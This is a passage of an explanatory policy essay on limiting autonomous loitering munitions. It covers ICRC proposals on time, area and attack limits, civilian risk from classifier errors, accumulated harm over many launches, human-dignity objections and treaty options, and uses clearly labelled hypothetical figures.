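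The ICRC's reading of the law is more demanding than its proposed limits. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon to attack troop carriers and could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. In the earlier example, the munition passed 50 civilian vehicles and had a 40% chance of attacking one if the carriers had left. A commander who knew that figure could reasonably expect such a strike. The unit could therefore respect every physical limit and still launch an unlawful attack. The ICRC does not say how small the chance would have to be for the attack to be lawful.

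### Keeping civilians out of the square

If there were no civilians in the square, no classifier error could kill one there. This demand would protect civilians from sensor errors better than any other, but the munition can't meet it alone. Somebody has to check before launch that the square is clear of civilians, and it has to stay clear until the warhead explodes or becomes inert.

A short flight makes that much easier. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 10 km in 12 minutes. To be sure that no car will enter the square during a 12-minute flight, the commander has to check that there are none within about 10 km of it, an area of roughly 400 km². With a five-minute timer, the distance falls to about 4 km and the area to about 90 km². If the surveillance pictures are already ten minutes old at launch, the commander has to check everything within 18 km for a 12-minute flight.

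These distances assume that cars can drive straight towards the square, so a river or a roadblock would shorten them. People already inside the square may be harder to rule out, because aerial pictures don't show a family in a cellar.

### Testing a target profile from outside

The munition's profile describes an armoured personnel carrier, which the ICRC counts as a military objective by nature. An outside party would want to know what else triggers the munition. Governments are unlikely to hand over source code or training data, so testers would probably have to work without seeing inside the software. They could replace the warhead with a lamp, present objects to the sensors one at a time, and record which ones light the lamp.

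How much testers can learn about what triggers a weapon depends on the kind of target profile it uses. Suppose a munition homes in on radar, and its profile is a band of frequencies. Covering 1 to 18 gigahertz in steps of 10 megahertz takes about 1,700 tests. Repeating them with 100 pulse patterns takes about 170,000 tests, or two days at one per second. The testers would then have a fairly complete list of the signals that trigger the munition, and could compare it with the signals of airport and weather radars.

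Heat images are too varied to test exhaustively. Even at a coarse 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Testers can only try a sample, so they can estimate an error rate but can't list everything that triggers the munition. A treaty that allowed only profiles simple enough to test exhaustively would be much easier to verify, but it would exclude many of the weapons that armies now want.

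An attack can also be unlawful when the target perfectly matches what the weapon is set to strike. Some armies build armoured ambulances on the same hull as their personnel carriers, and a heat sensor may not detect a painted red cross.

A ban on weapons triggered by people could be easier to check if designers added a magnetic sensor to the munition, like those in the fuzes of some anti-tank missiles. The sensor could let the warhead fire only next to several tonnes of steel, whatever the classifier's output, and testers could check it with steel plates of different weights. A person alone would not set off the warhead, but a bus would.

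Without that sensor, the munition might mistake three people around a fire for a hot engine and kill them. This would probably not breach the ban, because the wording in the ICRC's working paper covers weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people.

### What people still have to decide

Governments disagree about how much human control designers can build into a weapon before launch. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel told the expert group that people might exercise judgement without continuous supervision, through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Bangladesh wanted to prevent human involvement from becoming "merely remote or procedural".

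Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On that view, the munition's battery and single warhead help meet the requirement because they limit its possible effects. But the same munition could be a reasonable choice over an empty valley and a terrible one over a market, so somebody still has to judge the circumstances of each attack.

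The commander also has to consider other weapons. According to the ICRC, the duty to take precautions may require choosing one that would let a person intervene before the strike, if using it is feasible. A unit with a working video link and a remotely steered drone might therefore have to use the drone instead of the autonomous munition, even though the munition has a small battery.

Both the ICRC and campaigners have a further objection to the classifier. The ICRC wants to ban weapons with unpredictable effects, and it lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have them. Human Rights Watch says its proposed ban should cover complex systems whose learning algorithms produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects. An army using the munition could expect one explosion of fairly predictable size within 12 minutes, but it couldn't predict which vehicle would be destroyed.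 A strict version of either ban could therefore cover the munition whatever its physical limits.

### The wrong person inside the limits

The ICRC warns that the wrong person or object may trigger a strike "even within these limitations", meaning the restrictions that armed forces already observe. If the hypothetical munition hits a bus, its cap of one attack does not protect the passengers.

Every weapon sometimes kills the wrong people, and the law doesn't demand perfection. As a defense of the munition, however, this justifies only the risk that remains after the commander has taken every feasible precaution. It also requires some idea of how large the risk is, and the physical limits give only the worst case.

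### When limited weapons add up

Suppose an army launches 100 of the munitions a day for 30 days, each over its own square with one carrier and 50 civilian vehicles. Each munition has a 23% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, so the army should expect about 690 such attacks. On the earlier assumptions about passengers and bystanders, about 1,800 civilians would die, even though every munition stayed within its limits on time, area and number.

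The law may not require anyone to calculate that total beforehand. In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and strikes a target. Commanders may weigh the military advantage of several strikes together only if the strikes are connected, for example when munitions destroy the radars of a single air defence system. A commander could therefore judge each of the 3,000 launches acceptable without considering the 1,800 deaths. The duty to take precautions should force a change once the errors became known, but they would become known only if somebody counted them.

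Low prices would encourage launches on this scale. Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that cheap autonomous weapons would be highly expendable and could help armies that are short of soldiers.

The harm from drone strikes can add up. In Sudan, drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure doesn't show how many people died because of an autonomous decision.

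Swarms make the problem worse, because munitions that coordinate can behave in ways that none of them would alone. The ICRC doubts a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms, and thinks those based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A swarm of 100 single-warhead munitions still can't make more than 100 attacks, but tests of one munition would reveal little about where the swarm would strike.

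An army could address the accumulation problem with a limit that covers the whole campaign. American test ranges already limit risk per year as well as per mission. An army could declare a maximum number of launches per district each week, and stop launching after a second false engagement until someone finds the cause. Inspectors could check the number of launches against launch records and depot counts.

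The ICRC's demand for limits on the "scale" of use could cover such a cap. In the expert group's final session, one of the chair's revisions removed the mention of the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC said the phrase gave concrete guidance about scale and was not redundant. The accumulation problem suggests the ICRC was right, and that the number should apply to more than one weapon at a time.

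### The objection from human dignity

Some people would object to autonomous weapons that target humans even if the classifier never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people violate their dignity and dehumanise violence. It bases this on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which recognises everyone's inherent dignity. In a statement quoted by Blanchard, UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". OhmyNews reports that the Holy See, at the September talks, quoted Pope Leo XIV as saying that moral judgement can never be reduced to a machine's calculation.

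In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) makes a related argument about mercy. The law of war permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so the human capacity to hold back is central to how the law works. A soldier who finds three enemy conscripts asleep may lawfully shoot them, but may also decide not to. An autonomous weapon would attack them if they matched its target profile. Programmers could add rules for mercy, but only for situations they had thought of in advance.

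Physical limits don't answer either argument, since a shorter battery life doesn't change how the weapon treats the people it kills. Restricting the weapon to objects answers part of the dignity argument, because the weapon then never selects which people to attack. But a personnel carrier may have ten soldiers inside, who would die because their vehicle matched a heat pattern. The proposed bans on targeting people would not protect them. Supporters of the bans could say that soldiers in a vehicle have always risked dying with it, and that no machine has judged them as people. This distinction is coherent, but it doesn't make the attack less deadly for the soldiers.

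An artillery crew firing at a map reference may know nothing about the people it kills. If dignity requires a human being to consider each victim, much ordinary warfare fails the test too. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a person at least chose where and when to shell, and can be asked to justify that choice. Better error rates won't settle how much that matters, because it is a question of values. It would also be a mistake to expect a smaller containment area to satisfy someone who holds the dignity view.

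### Could machines make fewer mistakes?

Frightened, tired or angry soldiers make terrible mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the idea that machines could do better, partly because a machine doesn't need to protect itself and can wait. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed lethal action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

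In *AI in Weapons*, the Australian defence researchers Scholz and Galliott regard that as a hard problem, because the program must reason about everything that is permissible, including proportionality. They propose software that can only stop an attack. People would choose the target, and the weapon would abort if it unexpectedly detected a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. They think such software might have prevented a guided-bomb strike on a railway bridge as a passenger train was passing. They argue that banning AI in weapons "may prevent the development of solutions to current humanitarian crises".

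Software that stops a strike when it detects a red cross suits unreliable sensors rather well. If it misses a red cross, the bomb does what it would have done without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the strike fails, which may endanger the attacker's own troops but spares whoever is at the target. The software could work alongside a battery limit and an attack cap, since it can only reduce the number of strikes.

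Recognising the signs would still be difficult. An enemy could paint red crosses on its tanks, and Scholz and Galliott hope to detect this deception by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Surrender is even harder to recognise, because governments don't agree on what a white flag means. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender.

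This is a good argument for software that restrains attacks ordered by people, but it doesn't show that machines choose targets better than soldiers do. Scholz and Galliott don't give error rates for either. They argue mainly against campaigners who, they believe, want a complete ban on AI in weapons. The ICRC's proposals apply only to weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so they would leave the bomb that aborts its attack legal.

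A fair comparison would have soldiers and classifiers judge the same vehicles in the same conditions, and would account for how many vehicles each checks. Suppose soldiers check 50 civilian vehicles a day and mistake 2% of them for military ones, which is one mistake a day. A classifier with half their error rate that checks 500 a day makes five. A more accurate machine could therefore do more harm if it is used more widely, which is a reason to keep the limits.

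### Could tight limits lead to worse weapons?

Russia's claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm suggests another objection to strict limits. A unit that isn't allowed to launch the munition might shell the square instead. Suppose it fires 20 shells, each of which kills everyone within an area of 1,000 m², and 500 people per km² are outdoors. If the blast areas don't overlap, the shells would kill about ten civilians on average, compared with about 0.6 for the munition with one carrier in the square. On these invented figures, banning the munition would make the attack far deadlier.

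But proportionality also applies to the shells, and the unit may have other options. It could use a remotely steered drone, or wait until the carrier leaves the populated area. Many drones in the war in Ukraine have software that takes control only for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. The munition would cover that distance in about 17 seconds. If a person has already chosen the target, such software gives the weapon some resistance to jamming without requiring it to search for a target itself.

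Whether a limit pushes a unit towards artillery also depends on how much it restricts the munition's usefulness. The 12-minute battery barely restricts this unit, because the munition needs only 11 minutes to search the whole square. A five-minute timer would let it search just 45% of the square, and some commanders would then use artillery instead. A regulator could make this less likely by allowing enough time for one full search and controlling the remaining risk in other ways, such as a stricter match threshold. Near a town, though, five minutes may be the longest safe flight, which would justify leaving part of the square unsearched.

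### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law suffices, and the UN transcript records that Russia sees no need for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Britain has not gone that far, but its account of control supports part of the argument. According to the transcript, it told the expert group that control involves more than one person at one moment and includes governance of people and weapons throughout a weapon's life. On this view, the engineer who chooses the battery, the lawyer who reviews the munition and the commander who draws the square all contribute to control before launch.

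The ICRC accepts much of this. It says a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of its proposed limits, but that existing law "does not hold all the answers" and that governments disagree about which limits follow from that law.

At the expert group, the ICRC said that all the listed control measures, including limits on time and area, were required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Canada spoke next and said that it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. If Canada is right, an army could lawfully omit a time limit in some circumstances where the ICRC thinks it must have one.

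Existing law may be enough to guide a conscientious commander with good information. It is much less useful to an outside party, who can measure a battery but not whether a commander's expectations were reasonable. According to OhmyNews, Ireland told the September talks that humanitarian law was a floor, not a ceiling. On that view, governments can add a measurable limit without claiming that the law already contains it.

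The main danger of a fixed limit is that an army might treat "no more than 12 minutes" as permission to launch anywhere for 12 minutes. The ICRC responds that new limits would add to existing law, not replace it. A treaty would need to say so plainly.

### Rules by type and context

Blanchard thinks governments have trapped themselves in a "ban or bust" debate, as if their only choice were whether to negotiate a binding treaty. He and a colleague found that policymakers were weighing many more options. Rules could cover only humanitarian harm, or human rights and security as well. Governments could pursue a treaty, a political commitment or continued dialogue, and they could agree on everything at once or proceed in steps.

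Supporters of small steps think even non-binding guidance can influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. Others fear that a modest agreement would prevent a stronger one. Blanchard wants governments to be more open about their positions, but he admits that this could reveal new obstacles as well as hidden agreement.

Some governments are already moving towards different rules for different weapons. France told the September preparatory meeting that the experts' report confirms an approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, according to the UN transcript. The president of the November conference expects the next two years of talks to clarify which weapons belong in each group, Yeni Safak reports.

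A weapon's context matters at least as much as its type. Scholz and Galliott consider self-deactivating landmines much less problematic in a clearly marked zone, such as the one between the two Koreas. Similarly, a defensive gun on a warship in the open ocean may not need a 12-minute limit. The loitering munition could have a limit of 12 minutes over an empty valley and five minutes near a town, and its users could be forbidden to launch it over the town.

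A treaty could allow for this by having each government declare separate maximums for each type of weapon and setting. A government could still declare very high maximums, but other governments would see them and could ask, for example, why an attack would need a week of searching.
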